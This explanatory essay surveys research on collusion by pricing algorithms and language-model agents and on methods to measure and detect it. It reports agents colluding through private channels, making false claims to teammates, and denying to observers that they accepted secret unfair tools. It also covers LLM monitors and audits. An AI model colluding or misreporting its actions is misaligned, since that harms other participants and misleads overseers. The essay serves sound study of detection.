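Before language agents, most research on collusion by algorithms used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimates by trial and error. Q-learning can take longer to reach collusive prices than most firms could wait. According to Luo and colleagues, two Q-learning sellers in a well-known 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors took around 1.5 million rounds to settle on such prices.

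Fish and colleagues ran an experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 in which two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents could not exchange messages, and they did not know the demand formula or that their rival was a machine. Each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

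Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, with 21 runs of each. One prompt repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the other noted that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices over the last 50 rounds were above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, which brought profits close to the monopoly level. Some prices with the first prompt exceeded the monopoly price. Pricing that high lowers profits, so sellers who do it get a lower index than sellers who charge a little less.

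Results with newer models conflict. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold for GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Luo and colleagues used similar prompts with two smaller models and mostly found competition. GPT-5 nano immediately set the competitive price against almost any opponent, and GPT-5 mini usually did the same when it had no history of earlier play. Luo and colleagues could not repeat the original experiment because its models were no longer available. Their games lasted 50 rounds and allowed only four prices, so the difference could come from the models, the rules or both.

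GPT-5 mini did collude once Luo and colleagues gave it a suitable history. One version had previously played against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, and its prompt suggested predicting the other player's strategy and responding to it. Another had played against a Q-learning seller that colludes reliably. When these versions played themselves or each other, their payoffs were close to the monopoly level. The version with the tit-for-tat history could also bring some opponents back to high prices after a long spell of competition. It averaged 37 per cent on the index scale across six kinds of opponent, compared with 11 per cent for the version without a history. Collusion learned with one partner can therefore carry over to another, but these agents had all been steered towards it beforehand.

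Ghaemi's survey, *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, describes a study by Lin and co-authors of markets with several products. The agents were told only to maximise profit. Without communicating, they came to specialise in different products and charged well above competitive prices, and the division lasted for hundreds of rounds. Specialisation is not collusive by itself, because if agent A makes one product more cheaply and agent B another, they will also specialise under competition. But A can't then charge much more than B's cost of making the same product without giving B a reason to enter. A price well above B's cost is therefore better evidence of collusion than specialisation is.

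### Markets with messages

Most of the experiments above had two sellers. A pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) had between three and eight agents, all with the same wholesale cost and each seeking its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", a proposal to divide the market, and by round 3 the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

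Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without any direct channel, matching one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because competition also drives sellers with the same costs and identical goods to a single price, roughly their cost. How far the matched price was above cost would be more informative, but Anthropic's description of the game gives no competitive benchmark. The agreed price floors are much clearer evidence, since competing sellers have no reason to set them.

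In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated such markets and found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another directly. The tendency to collude also varied between models and changed with oversight and with urgent demands from authority figures.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on LessWrong, reports a related experiment with three buyers, three sellers, eight rounds and an optional message channel. The experiment covered 13 models. The experimenter had a language model, o3, read the game logs and score anticompetitive conduct out of 10, rather than comparing profits with a benchmark. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. Because o3 was also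 one of the 13 models tested, it scored some of its own games.

Reading the messages can reveal details of collusion that a profit index misses. In one game, a seller running GPT-4o proposed to ask 70 while its partner asked 71, so that it would win the round, and to let the partner win the next. The result of one round would show only a winner and a loser, but the messages reveal the rotation. They also show which sellers belong to the cartel, which can't be determined from average profit.

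Some of the high scores are debatable, though. When the experimenter stopped sellers from messaging each other, a seller running Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. o3 scored this 9 out of 10, but buyers and sellers also agree on prices in ordinary trade. The messages don't show whether this pair harmed the other traders, because that depends on what those traders would otherwise have earned.

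### High prices without collusion

Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as occurring whenever learning algorithms produce above-competitive outcomes that no human designed them to produce. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a narrower definition, which Courthoud (2021) quotes in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*. He says that firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it.

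The two definitions give different results when sellers are bad at finding the best price. Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market happen to charge 1.92, roughly the monopoly price, and never try a lower price. Each earns 0.34, so the index is 100 per cent. Either could earn 0.41 by cutting its price to 1.66, and the other would not react, so the price stays high only because neither seller experiments.

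Luo and colleagues mention a related criticism that the settings that produce high prices in the Q-learning studies may be poor choices that a better algorithm would beat. The pair that scored 58 per cent at the start of this section is an example. Both sellers started from random estimates and earned 0.29 against each other. Against sellers that had trained beforehand, the same kind of seller earned only 0.25 to 0.27, while its opponents earned 0.28 to 0.31. A firm that noticed this would switch algorithms, and the high prices might not last.

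Fish and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by choosing GPT-4 after it did best in a market with a single seller. That rules out gross incompetence, but finding the best price is harder when a rival reacts. The prices above the monopoly level also suggest the agents were not optimising very precisely.

If a rival does punish price cuts, the cut to 1.66 looks much less attractive. It still raises the seller's profit from 0.34 to 0.41, but if the rival responds with even one round of competitive pricing, the seller earns at most 0.22 in that round. The seller therefore gains 0.07 in this round and loses at least 0.12 in the next, which is worthwhile only if it cares much less about the next round than about this one.

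### Testing for punishment

Fish and colleagues looked for this pattern in their price records. On average, an agent lowered or raised its price after its rival did the same, and the response faded over several rounds. The response was larger and lasted longer with the prompt that had led to higher prices. This is consistent with agents rewarding and punishing each other, but an agent that merely imitated its rival would produce similar prices.

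Fish and colleagues also examined whether the agents avoided price cuts for fear of a price war. Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned price wars, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars, erased its other notes and let it set prices again. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the warning. Fear of a price war can therefore raise prices, but the agents mentioned it so rarely that it is unlikely to fully explain their high prices.

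An experimenter can test how a rival responds to a price cut by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round, then letting both sellers carry on as usual. Price records alone can't show this response if no seller cut its price. Courthoud ran this test with two Q-learning sellers. The profit of the seller that cut its price rose in that round, then fell below its usual level for a few rounds before recovering.

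The rival kept its price high throughout, so it was not punishing the cut, although the result looks like punishment. Courthoud had designed the market so that neither seller could see the other's prices. The seller that had made the cut lowered its price further in the next rounds, at its own expense, because it had learned to follow a low price with a lower one. This pattern made price cuts look unprofitable during training, and prices ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. Banning algorithms from using rivals' prices might therefore not prevent high prices. Anyone running a forced-deviation test should check what the rival did as well as what the deviating seller earned.

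Courthoud's retraining method tests whether a seller can find a better long-term strategy, rather than whether a one-round price cut is profitable. It freezes one seller's strategy, resets the other seller to its exploratory stage and trains it again. The retrained seller learned to exploit the frozen one and earned more when the two had been colluding, but retraining brought no improvement when the frozen seller always charged the competitive price.

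Courthoud acknowledges that authorities could hardly require this of firms, since retraining is expensive and all the rivals would have to stop learning during it. A cheaper version retrains an algorithm on one firm's recent records. In simulations, this did not change competitive sellers' strategies, but it moved collusive sellers towards lower prices. When the sellers could see each other's prices, however, the new strategies were not significantly more profitable than the old ones, which suggests they overfitted the limited data.

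Luo and colleagues used a method that could serve the same purpose for language agents. They asked the model for a price 16 times in each situation, estimated its strategy from the answers and calculated the best reply directly. The estimate is rough because it takes only the last round's prices into account, while the agent's prompt contained the full history.

Courthoud argues that retraining changes a seller's strategy only if the sellers were colluding, but the experiments compare collusion only with competitive pricing. Retraining distinguishes collusion less clearly when the comparison also includes weak optimisation and well-enforced collusion.

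| How the sellers behave | Index | Forced price cut | Retraining one seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | Near 0 | Does not pay even at first | No gain |
| They charge high prices and punish every profitable departure | High | Pays briefly, then costs more | No gain |
| They charge high prices and punish simple cuts, but a cleverer strategy can get round the punishment | High | Pays briefly, then costs more | Gain |
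| They charge high prices because they have not found better ones | High | Pays, and the rival does not respond | Gain |

Retraining therefore misses the best-enforced collusion and can misclassify poor optimisation as collusion. The first error could easily arise in practice, since Luo and colleagues found Q-learning strategies so robust that even an opponent making the best possible reply would still collude with them. Combining the tests helps distinguish collusion from poor optimisation. Poor optimisation is an unlikely explanation for high profits if a forced price cut brings a costly response from the rival and retraining finds nothing better.

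With three or more sellers, the result also depends on which seller the tester retrains. In the market where A and B collude and C does not, C already charges its best price given theirs, so retraining C against frozen rivals would not raise its profit. Retraining A would raise its profit from 0.146 to 0.157, since A could undercut B.

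## How is collusion measured when the members are known?

An experimenter can identify a coalition's members by choosing them or by recording which agents agree to join. The experimenter then has to measure how much the coalition gained and who lost as a result. Nakamura and colleagues chose two members of a team at random, gave them a private channel and compared the pair's results with those of their teammates. Zeng and Rudzicz offered agents secret tools for colluding and let them choose their partners.

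### The team's task

Colosseum, an audit by Nakamura and colleagues, gives the agents a distributed constraint optimisation problem. In this kind of problem, each agent controls some choices, each with a finite list of options, and the team's score is a sum of smaller functions that each depend on a few of the choices. In the job game, every agent controls one choice with four options, and the team's score could be the sum of the agents' points.

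The designer wants the team to maximise $F_n$, the intended objective in the definition of $\Delta$-collusion, while a coalition may pursue its own objective $F_c$, such as its members' joint reward. The private-channel experiment measures $\Delta$ against the same team without the private channel. Nakamura and colleagues also replace $F_n$ with other quantities, including the coalition advantage and the message score described below.

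Nakamura and colleagues intend the audit for finished runs. It takes little computation on this kind of task because an auditor can calculate what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently from the score formula, without running the agents again. In one environment, the agents act for software engineers who claim tickets. The team scores more for completing more tickets and higher-priority ones, and loses points for the cost to each engineer and for duplicate claims. The other two environments involve running hospital departments and scheduling meetings. In all three, the agents discuss their plans for several rounds and then act.

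### Coalition advantage

Let $r_i(x)$ be the part of the team's score that agent $i$ earns when everyone's choices are $x$. If the agents actually chose $\tilde x$, agent $i$'s regret is

$$\delta_i(\tilde x) = \max_{x_i} r_i(x_i \oplus \tilde x_{-i}) - r_i(\tilde x),$$

where $\tilde x_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actual choices. An agent with zero regret could not have earned more by changing its own choice. The coalition mean regret is the average over the members, and the coalition advantage is the outsiders' mean regret minus the coalition's.

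Suppose two colluding agents have regrets of 0.05 and 0.15, and two outsiders have regrets of 0.30 and 0.40. The coalition advantage is

$$\frac{0.30 + 0.40}{2} - \frac{0.05 + 0.15}{2} = 0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25.$$

The members came closer to their best available choices than the outsiders did. This might be because the members colluded, but the outsiders might also be worse at the task, so the difference needs to be compared with a baseline.

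### Regret with everyone else held fixed

The formula changes one agent's choice at a time and holds the others fixed, so it can miss collusion entirely. The pact in the job game, where A and B always claim the light jobs, is a Nash equilibrium, so everyone's regret is 0. The coalition advantage is therefore 0 even though A and B earn twice as much as C and D.

If two agents could share a light job and earn 2.5 each, C and D would each have a regret of 0.5. The coalition advantage would be 0.5, although the pact and everyone's actual payoffs would be the same. The measure depends on whether an outsider acting alone could have escaped the harm. In the three-person majority game, C loses 1 whatever it does, so its regret is 0 and the coalition advantage of the pact between A and B is again 0. The coalition advantage is also 0 for every other strongly collusive pact with no randomness.

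The formula also leaves out what the members could have achieved together. Suppose A and B each do a small job for 2 points, while a larger job would pay them 5 points each but needs both of them. If only one switches, it earns nothing, so each has zero regret. A joint calculation would compare the pair's 4 points with the 10 they could have earned:

$$\max_{x_S} \sum_{i \in S} r_i(x_S \oplus \tilde x_{-S}) - \sum_{i \in S} r_i(\tilde x) = 10 - 4 = 6.$$

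Finding a coalition's best joint plan means checking every combination of its members' options. For a pair with ten options each, that is 100 combinations instead of 20 separate choices. Without this search, a coalition that missed its best plan can look as successful as one that found it.

Favours between members create the opposite problem. In Liar's Bar, a player earns 2 points for challenging a bluff. A colluder that lets its partner's bluff pass gives up those points, so on that decision alone the formula would count the favour as a mistake and lower the coalition advantage. The partner may repay the favour later, but Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their audit omits memory and delayed outcomes. Two sellers who took turns winning an auction would cause the same problem.

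### A private channel for two agents

In the latest version of their paper, Nakamura and colleagues report an experiment with nineteen models. They gave two agents a private channel in addition to the team's public one. In one condition, the prompts did not mention collusion and presented both channels in the same way. In the other, the prompt told the two agents that they were in a secret coalition and should maximise its joint reward. The control runs had only the public channel.

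Nakamura and colleagues call collusion without such a prompt "unprompted collusion". They looked for it by checking the coalition advantage and having a language model score the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Change from the control runs | Without a prompt to collude | With a prompt to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.89% of models (11 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
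| Message score rose by at least 1 | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

The figure of 57.89 per cent is weak evidence, because it counts even the smallest increase. If the channel had no effect and each model were equally likely to go up or down, 11 or more of the 19 would go up about a third of the time. The figure with a prompt is more convincing, since 15 or more would go up by chance only about 1 per cent of the time.

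The paper's appendix reports significance tests for agents that were not prompted to collude. The private channel raised their coalition advantage by an average of 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19 and a p-value of 0.25. It raised the message score by an average of 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The channel therefore reliably changed the agents' messages, but there is no reliable evidence that it changed their actions across models.

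The paper describes the result in two ways that are hard to reconcile. The main text uses the percentages to conclude that agents without a prompt tend towards hidden collusion, which appears in actions but not in messages. The appendix concludes that their collusion is mainly attempted, appearing in messages but not reliably in actions. The appendix's conclusion is better supported, because the percentages were calculated with unequal thresholds. Any rise counted for actions, but messages had to rise by a full point, so a typical rise of half a point was left out.

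Nakamura and colleagues then increased the runs for GPT-4.1-mini from 10 random seeds to 50. Across the 50 seeds, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They describe this result as exploratory because they picked the model for its large rise in the first runs. If the 50 seeds include the original 10, the result also reuses some of the data that led them to pick it. A fresh set of runs would be a better test.

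Even if the effect were clear, its cause would be uncertain. The private channel lets two agents hide messages from the others, but it also gives them more opportunity to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues say they can't fully separate these two explanations. One way to separate them would be to give the pair an extra channel that the whole team can read. If the pair gained just as much, secrecy would not explain the gain.

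### Messages and actions

Nakamura and colleagues found weak negative correlations across models between the change in a model's collusive messages and the change in its advantage, −0.24 without a prompt to collude and −0.14 with one. Neither differs significantly from zero. The upper ends of the confidence intervals are only 0.24 and 0.33, which makes a strong positive relationship across models unlikely, although noisy estimates for each model could hide one. Because the correlations compare models with each other, they don't show whether a given model gains more in the runs where it writes more collusive messages.

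One reason for a gap is the "collusion on paper" mentioned earlier. Nakamura and colleagues examined a failed attempt by Kimi-K2 agents prompted to collude. To test whether the colluders failed because other agents claimed the best tickets first, the researchers let the colluders move first. This barely helped. The colluders had better choices available but didn't take them.

The message score is also imperfect because it averages three GPT-5.4 scores, each from a separate prompt. The prompts cover whether collusion occurred, whether agents tried to tamper with others' decisions, and whether they planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others. A pair that quietly divides up the best tickets might score high on the first and low on the other two, which would lower its average even though it colluded.

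To check GPT-5.4's scores, three people rated 36 transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. The rank correlation between GPT-5.4 and the median human rating was 0.67 for the first prompt, but 0.37 and 0.42 for the other two. Nakamura and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual annotator did. That is generous for the second prompt, where GPT-5.4's correlation with the other annotators was 0.42 and an individual annotator's was 0.66. The difference was not statistically significant, but 36 transcripts are too few to rule out a real difference.

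Writing style may also affect the scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short, direct messages, and its score did not change when it had a private channel. Models whose scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote longer messages and seemed more inclined to coordinate. Nakamura and colleagues say it is unclear which features of the messages explain the difference. Some of the rise could therefore reflect ordinary teamwork in wordier messages.

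### Members with more power

A coalition's success also depends on who is in it. In the hospital environment, most agents run one department each, and a resource provisioner holds supplies that it can send to hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues compared coalitions that included the provisioner with coalitions of department agents only. They told some coalitions to benefit themselves without harming the overall result, some to benefit themselves even if that harmed the overall result, and others to harm the overall result even if they did worse themselves.

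When a coalition that included the provisioner tried to benefit itself, the team's normalised regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as without a coalition. The members' own regret was between 0.02 and 0.08, and they usually had a positive coalition advantage. An auditor who looked only for a drop in the team's score would find nothing wrong. When such a coalition tried to cause damage, it raised the team's regret to between 0.16 and 0.3.

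Coalitions of departments had fewer useful actions. When they tried to benefit themselves without harming the overall result, their own regret was between 0.2 and 0.32. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that powerful agents need closer monitoring. This seems sensible, though the experiment used only five random seeds. The prompts also included detailed strategies that the researchers had refined by hand, so the results are better evidence of what a well-instructed coalition can do than of what agents will do on their own.

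In the ticket environment, the researchers also told colluders to influence their teammates by presenting poor choices as helpful, claiming authority or offering favours. They tested each tactic on three models and three communication networks. Presenting poor choices as helpful and claiming authority each lowered the coalition's average regret in five of the nine combinations, and offering favours did so in three. Claiming authority and offering favours sometimes more than doubled the coalition's regret because both colluders went for the same ticket. Presenting poor choices as helpful never raised it by more than 40 per cent.

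### Two mitigations

Nakamura and colleagues tested two ways to limit the harm. The first was an audit, in which a monitor running the same model as the agents, GPT-5.4-mini, read the private messages and used the public board to report any coalition planning. Over 40 paired runs with a prompt to collude, the audit cut the coalition advantage by 89 per cent, from 3.799 to 0.417. The confidence interval for the reduction was wide (0.709 to 6.055) but excluded zero.

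The monitor's instructions were to flag any private agreement between agents about who would take which task, whether or not it affected anyone else. Even an agreement to avoid duplicating work would count. The test shows that exposing private plans can disrupt a coalition, but not that the monitor can distinguish collusion from ordinary coordination. The operator must also be able to read the channel.

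The second mitigation dealt with false claims in the meeting environment. Colluders told the other agents that a participant was away all week. Without a way to check, agents accepted the claim in 8 of 40 cases. When the researchers put a reliable record of the participant's availability in every agent's prompt, agents accepted it in none of 40 cases. This works only for claims that someone can check against a trusted record. A colluder's claim about its own skills or preferences might be harder to verify.

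### Agents that choose to collude

In Colosseum, the researchers decide which agents get the private channel, so they know the members from the start. Zeng and Rudzicz instead let agents form their own pairs. They offer an agent a secret tool, and if it accepts, it names a partner, who receives a separate invitation. The tool becomes active only if both agree.

One tool was a private communication channel, through which the agents had to devise their own collusion. The other gave the pair secret hints containing a strategy the researchers had written, such as never challenging each other in Liar's Bar. In the standard offer, the researchers told the agents that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players.

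Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. Recognising the unfairness did not determine whether a model accepted, since GPT-4.1 mentioned an unfair advantage in 90 per cent of its explanations for accepting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87.5 per cent of its explanations for refusing.

Acceptance depended heavily on how the offer was worded. When the offer no longer described the tool as unfair or directed against other players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent. Explicit ethical concerns instead reduced acceptance to between 0 and 16 per cent among all the larger models. Acceptance also depended partly on the goal. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the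 instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100 to 14 per cent, though it still always accepted the channel.

Accepting an offer did not always lead to an active pair. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hints, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner 97 and 95 per cent of the time, respectively, and it always refused. Only 3 and 5 per cent of their offers led to an active tool. An acceptance rate therefore measures willingness to collude, which can differ sharply from how often collusion is possible. A single model that refuses can also block many pairs, at least while the others keep inviting it.

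The wording also affected three of four newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 accepted every neutrally worded offer of the channel when the prompt did not mention an evaluator. When the offer called the channel unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 10 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5 never and Claude Opus 5 always.

Zeng and Rudzicz then asked agents that had accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. In 72 of 456 cases, the agent denied it, and in 65 of those it had also kept the tool. Almost all the denials occurred when the agent was told in its prompt that the observer could see only its public report and not the record of its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied accepting in that situation, but it often denied accepting fair tools too, so its denials were not specific to collusion. Researchers should therefore use system records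 rather than agents' reports to identify a coalition's members.

### Gains and harm in two games

Zeng and Rudzicz measured the effects of the tools in Liar's Bar and in Cleanup. In Cleanup, four players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also "zap" a neighbour, which freezes it for five steps. Four small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, played both games. The table shows mean scores per player before and after the tool became active.

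| Game and tool | Colluding pair, before and after | Outsiders, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Bar, channel | 10.33, then 31.80 | 2.99, then 3.06 |
| Liar's Bar, hints | 11.88, then 21.89 | 2.36, then 3.08 |
| Cleanup, channel | 6.79, then 5.87 | 5.54, then 0.32 |
| Cleanup, hints | 6.35, then 6.61 | 6.19, then 0.06 |

In Liar's Bar, the pair gained a lot while the outsiders' scores barely changed. In Cleanup, the outsiders lost almost everything while the pair did not clearly gain. Weak collusion requires both a gain for the pair and a loss for the outsiders, so comparing scores before and after does not establish it in either game.

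Zeng and Rudzicz argue that both games meet the definition when the baseline is a separate set of runs without tools. For Liar's Bar, the earlier conclusion that Mike and Luke were weakly collusive is based on this comparison. But the outsiders in the channel runs averaged only 2.99 even before the channel opened, compared with 3.90 over the same games in the runs without tools, so the channel probably did not cause the difference.

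For Cleanup, Zeng and Rudzicz cite the pair's cumulative score, which rose above its level in the runs without tools. But with the channel, the pair averaged 5.87 after activation, slightly less than the 5.96 the same players averaged over the same games without tools. The evidence that the pair benefited is therefore weak, though the harm to outsiders is hard to dispute.

Judging the games by the players' total score would give another answer. In Cleanup with the channel, the four players' total fell from about 25 apples a game to 12, so the pair would be $\Delta$-collusive for any $\Delta$ up to about 12. In Liar's Bar with the channel, the total rose from about 27 points to 70, so a test that looks for a drop in the total would find no collusion.

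The pair's behaviour helps explain both results. In Liar's Bar, the colluders challenged 97.6 per cent of plays before they had the channel and 30.7 per cent afterwards, which let more of each other's bluffs succeed. In Cleanup, they zapped about as often as before, but Zeng and Rudzicz suggest that they could still harm the outsiders by sparing each other and choosing the same targets.

These results come from only three runs per condition. Games within a run share a history, so Zeng and Rudzicz treat their significance tests as exploratory. Each player also kept the same model throughout, so comparing colluders with outsiders also means comparing different models, and a different pairing might have produced different results.

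Zeng and Rudzicz tested only for weak collusion, so they did not establish whether the pact was a Nash equilibrium. The scoring rules of Liar's Bar give some reason to doubt that it was. A player who knows that its partner is bluffing can earn 2 points by breaking the pact and challenging. The pact would be an equilibrium only if the player later lost at least as many points as a result, for example because the partner retaliated or stopped sharing its cards. An experimenter could test this by making one colluder break the pact and observing how its partner responds.

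## How can the colluding agents be identified from their play?

Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents belonged to a coalition because they had chosen the members. The operator of a poker site or a marketplace has only a record of what everyone did and must work out from it who was acting together. Three players have five possible coalition structures (no coalition, any one of three pairs, or all three together), and six players have 203.

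An operator can search the record for players who help each other, or design new games in which allies would act differently from strangers. If the players negotiate, the operator can also look for agreements in their messages and estimate which ones they will keep.

### The collusion table

Mazrooei and colleagues estimate how much each player's actions helped or harmed every other player. They begin with a value function $V_j(h)$, which estimates how much player $j$ will win on average once the game has reached situation $h$. If player $k$ raises the bet and $j$'s expected winnings go from 10 to 14, the raise was worth 4 to $j$. The collusion value $C(j,k)$ is the sum of these changes over all of $k$'s actions in a game:

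$$C(j,k) = \sum_{h \,:\, k \text{ acts at } h} \big[V_j(ha) - V_j(h)\big].$$

Here $ha$ is the situation after $k$ takes action $a$ in situation $h$. A positive value means that $k$'s actions helped $j$. The value function depends on the full state of the game, including cards that only one player can see, so the analyst needs a complete record of the game.

Luck also changes what players can expect to win. Mazrooei and colleagues treat chance as an extra player whose actions are the deals of the cards. Every change in $j$'s expected winnings then comes from a player or from chance, and together these changes explain $j$'s final payoff:

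$$u_j = V_j(\text{start}) + \sum_k C(j,k) + C(j,\text{chance}).$$

Their example is a single hand between players A, B and C, each of whom expected to win 0 at the start. The collusion table below shows the collusion values. (The original prints C's effect on A as +2, but the totals require +1.)

| | Effect of A's actions | Effect of B's actions | Effect of C's actions | Effect of chance | Final payoff |
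|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| On B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| On C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

A and B both lost money because C had very good cards, so their actual results give no reason to suspect them. Without the effect of chance, A would be up 11, B would be up 4 and C would be down 15.

Mazrooei and colleagues calculate two scores for each pair of players. The total impact score adds up the two players' effects on themselves and on each other. The marginal impact score compares each player's effect on its partner with its average effect on everyone else. For example, A's actions raised B's payoff by 8 and lowered C's by 5, a difference of 13, while B's actions raised A's payoff by 13 and lowered C's by 7, a difference of 20.

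| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = 12 | (8 + 5) + (13 + 7) = 33 |
| A and C | −3 + 1 − 5 − 3 = −10 | (−5 − 8) + (1 − 2) = −14 |
| B and C | −6 + 2 − 7 − 3 = −14 | (−7 − 13) + (2 − 1) = −19 |

A and B are the obvious suspects on both scores. Poker is a zero-sum game, so each player's column adds up to 0. With three players, a pair's total impact therefore equals the harm the pair did to the third player. Here A did 5 of harm to C and B did 7, so the pair's total impact is 12.

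An analyst can also use the table to detect the pact in the three-person majority game, where the coalition advantage was 0. Suppose the value function assumes that players name one another at random, and the analyst processes the choices in the order A, B, C. When A names B, B's expected payoff rises from 0 to 3/8 and C's falls to −3/8. When B names A, A gains 1/2, B gains another 1/8 and C loses another 5/8. C's choice then makes no difference. The total impact of A and B is 3/8 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1, which is the whole coalition gain. They would also score 1 if they named each other by chance, so the analyst has to average over many rounds.

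### A test with poker programs

Mazrooei and colleagues had no records of human games with known colluders, so they created 14 poker programs. The programs played a three-player version of limit hold'em with only two betting rounds. To make two programs collude, the researchers trained them with counterfactual regret minimisation and counted 90 per cent of each one's winnings as its partner's too.

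The choice of 90 per cent came from experiments with different weights. In *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, Mazrooei (2012) measured the pair's joint winnings against an honest player in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per hand. The pair won 4.0 with a weight of 30 per cent and 58.7 with 90 per cent, but only 52.7 with 99.9 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, the partners value each other's money almost as much as their own, so they play almost at random once the outsider has folded.

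There were seven types of program, each in a strong and a weak version:

- two colluders, which cooperated when they met and otherwise played honestly
- an honest player
- a defender, which played defensively only when both colluders were present
- a paranoid player, which always played defensively
- two accidental colluders, one of which always played as if allied with the player on its right and the other with the player on its left.

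Each of the 364 possible trios played a million hands. The researchers averaged each pair's scores over all the trios it appeared in and ranked the 91 pairs. They did this with two value functions from honest strategies, one from the strong honest player's strategy and the other from a strategy between the strong and weak versions in quality.

| Value function | Score | Strong colluders | Weak colluders |
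|---|---|---|---|
| Strong strategy | Total impact | 1st (100.6) | 2nd (38.6) |
| Strong strategy | Marginal impact | 2nd (109.2) | 3rd (45.4) |
| Intermediate strategy | Total impact | 1st (89.0) | 4th (30.6) |
| Intermediate strategy | Marginal impact | 2nd (110.7) | 3rd (41.7) |

The collusion table identifies colluders much better than ranking pairs by their winnings. Mazrooei's ranking by money put the strong colluders first but the weak colluders 11th, behind nine pairs of strong players with no pact. The table avoids most of this problem because it counts a weak opponent's mistakes as effects of that opponent's own actions, so the players who profit from them don't look like allies.

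Every pair that ranked above a true pair consisted of accidental colluders. The two programs that favoured the player on their right ranked first on marginal impact with both value functions. This makes sense because at a three-player table, one of them always has the other on its right and plays to help it. This looks like collusion, but the programs had no agreement and would have helped any player in that seat.

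The 95 per cent confidence interval for each score was about ±15, so the strong colluders' total impact was clearly higher than any other pair's. The weak colluders' score of 38.6, however, was indistinguishable from the accidental colluders' 37.5 and 34.9.

Mazrooei and colleagues emphasise that their method ranks suspects and does not decide, with statistical significance, whether a particular pair is colluding. The confidence interval shows how precisely they measured a score, not how high an honest pair might score. Some pair would rank first even if everyone were honest. A test for collusion needs a threshold and an estimate of how often honest groups exceed it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), for example, requires a monitor to choose between the hypotheses that nobody colludes and that some group does.

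The scores also cover only pairs of agents. A coalition of three might appear as three suspicious pairs, but some coalitions show no sign of collusion in any pair.

### What can go wrong with the scores

The method depends heavily on a reasonable value function. Mazrooei also tried one that assumed all players would call, or match the current bet, for the rest of the hand. With this function, in a match between the two strong colluders and an honest player, the pair made up of one colluder and the honest player had a total impact of 456, compared with 401 for the colluding pair. Only one of the five scores Mazrooei tried ranked the colluding pair first, and by a small margin.

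The always-call value function gives misleading results because real players often fold. When a player folds a bad hand, the function counts this as a large saving, because it is calculated as if the player would keep putting money in. With three identical honest players, it produced collusion values as large as 572, while the value function that used a trained strategy produced values between −1.5 and 1.1 in a similar match. The value function doesn't have to match how the players play exactly, since the intermediate strategy worked nearly as well as the strong one, but it can't be wildly different.

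Scoring pairs of players by how much they benefit each other worked badly, even with a good value function. It ranked the strong colluders ninth and the weak colluders 17th. The colluders gained a lot as a pair, but not mainly by passing money to each other. An investigator who looks only for direct favours could therefore miss colluders who profit by driving the outsider from the hand.

Mazrooei also tested much weaker colluders that could distinguish only good cards from bad ones. They lost 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand between them, and none of the scores detected them. Missing them may not be a mistake if collusion is defined by payoffs, because colluders who lose money have not achieved collusion. But an operator who wants to catch attempts at collusion would need other evidence.

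### Collusion tables for language agents

In principle, an experimenter could estimate the value function without a formula by stopping a game after each action, letting honest agents finish it many times and averaging their payoffs. With language agents, this would take a lot of computation. The honest agents would also have to resemble the agents under investigation, or ordinary differences in style would distort the table.

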